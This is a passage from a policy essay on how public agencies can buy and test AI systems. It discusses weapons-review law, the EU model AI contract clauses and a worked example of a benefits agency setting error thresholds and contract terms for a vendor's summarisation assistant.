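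International law offers a less encouraging precedent. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law before using it. Goussac and Boulanin explain that the treaty does not define "new" or "weapon", so it is unclear whether software that proposes targets counts as a weapon, or whether an update makes it new. The duty binds only states that have joined the treaty, and the United States has not. A law on AI purchases would have to specify which systems it covers and which updates require another test.

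The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply high-risk systems. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has also written model contract clauses that turn similar duties into promises to the buyer, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. They developed from terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases of algorithms.

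The European clauses are voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many contracts contain them or whether the systems bought under them work better. They leave subjects such as price and liability to the rest of the contract. An agency that copies them without choosing an acceptable error rate or a penalty may get little more than documents.

Legal requirements raise costs for every vendor, and small companies may find them hardest to afford. They can also become outdated, as the Pentagon's rules on wiring did. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring tests only for high-impact uses and letting independent testers choose the test questions. The law would then specify who tests, when, and who sees the results, which change more slowly than the technology.

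### An assistant nobody asked for

Suppose a benefits agency keeps its claimants' files in software it has used for years. The vendor announces that the next update will add an AI assistant that summarises files and drafts letters. The assistant will be free until the licence comes up for renewal in 18 months. Nobody at the agency asked for it, and the licence has no terms on AI.

The agency has bargaining power even though replacing the software would cost millions, because it can keep the assistant switched off and be no worse off than it is now. The vendor wants people to use the assistant so that it can charge for it later. The agency is therefore in a stronger position before it switches the assistant on than it will be a year afterwards, when staff have got used to it.

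The agency should first ask what problem the assistant would solve. Summaries could help if caseworkers spend an hour reading each file, but they won't if the delays come from missing medical records. The agency should also decide whether the use is high-impact. Tidying up letters may not be, but producing summaries that determine who gets paid probably is, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

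Next come questions for the vendor, each with a term that makes the answer binding.

| Question | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Can the agency keep the assistant off, for everyone or for some staff? | An off switch for the whole life of the licence |
| Where do claimants' records go, and who can read them? | No training on the agency's data, and deletion when the agency asks |
| Which company's model does the assistant use, and how often does it change? | 30 days' notice of a change, with access to the new version for testing |
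| What mistakes does the vendor already know about? | A list of known failures, kept up to date |
| Can the agency run many test files automatically? | Tools for testing, and a right to repeat the test at any time |
| What will the assistant cost after renewal? | A maximum price, and a right to stop using it without a penalty |

A federal agency may not have to draft all of this, because officials can add the GSA clause to existing contracts, as Will reports. But the clause sets no pass mark, so the agency has to choose one.

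To do so, the agency can estimate how many mistakes it can afford. Assume that the assistant would write 100,000 summaries a year and save $1 million in staff time. A serious error, such as leaving out a disability, costs $2,000 on average if nobody notices it, and caseworkers notice 80% of them. If r is the share of summaries with a serious error, the yearly cost is

100,000 × r × 0.2 × $2,000 = $40 million × r.

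The errors cost as much as the assistant saves when r is 2.5%. At 1% they cost $400,000, so the assistant is worth having, but at 3% they cost $1.2 million, which is more than it saves. The calculation assumes that staff make no serious errors in their own summaries. The agency should check a sample of those too, because an assistant with a 2% error rate would be an improvement if staff make errors more often than that.

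The agency then takes 500 old files that the vendor has never seen, removes the names, and has the assistant summarise them in a separate test copy of the software. Two caseworkers check each summary. Before the test, the agency decides to accept the assistant if no more than nine summaries contain a serious error. If errors are independent, an assistant that makes serious errors in 1% of summaries passes about 97% of the time, and one that makes them in 3% passes about 7% of the time. At 20 minutes per check, the checking takes about 333 hours, or $20,000 at $60 an hour.

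The agency needs to test the 80% catch rate separately, because people may check less carefully once they trust a tool. It can plant errors in some of the summaries and count how many the caseworkers find. If they catch only half, the yearly cost at a 1% error rate rises from $400,000 to $1 million, and the whole saving disappears.

If the assistant passes, the agency can give it to 20 caseworkers for three months before anyone else gets it. The agency can also repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. If the vendor refuses the terms on data or testing, the agency can keep the assistant turned off, or allow it only for letters that contain no personal records. It can also try rival models on USAi to see whether a separate product would do the job.

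The hardest case is a vendor that will not let the agency turn a feature off, as some cities found. The agency can still block the feature through its own network or user permissions, if the software allows this, and tell staff not to use the feature for decisions. If neither works, it should record the refusal and start looking for other suppliers while it still has 18 months before the renewal date to move its files.
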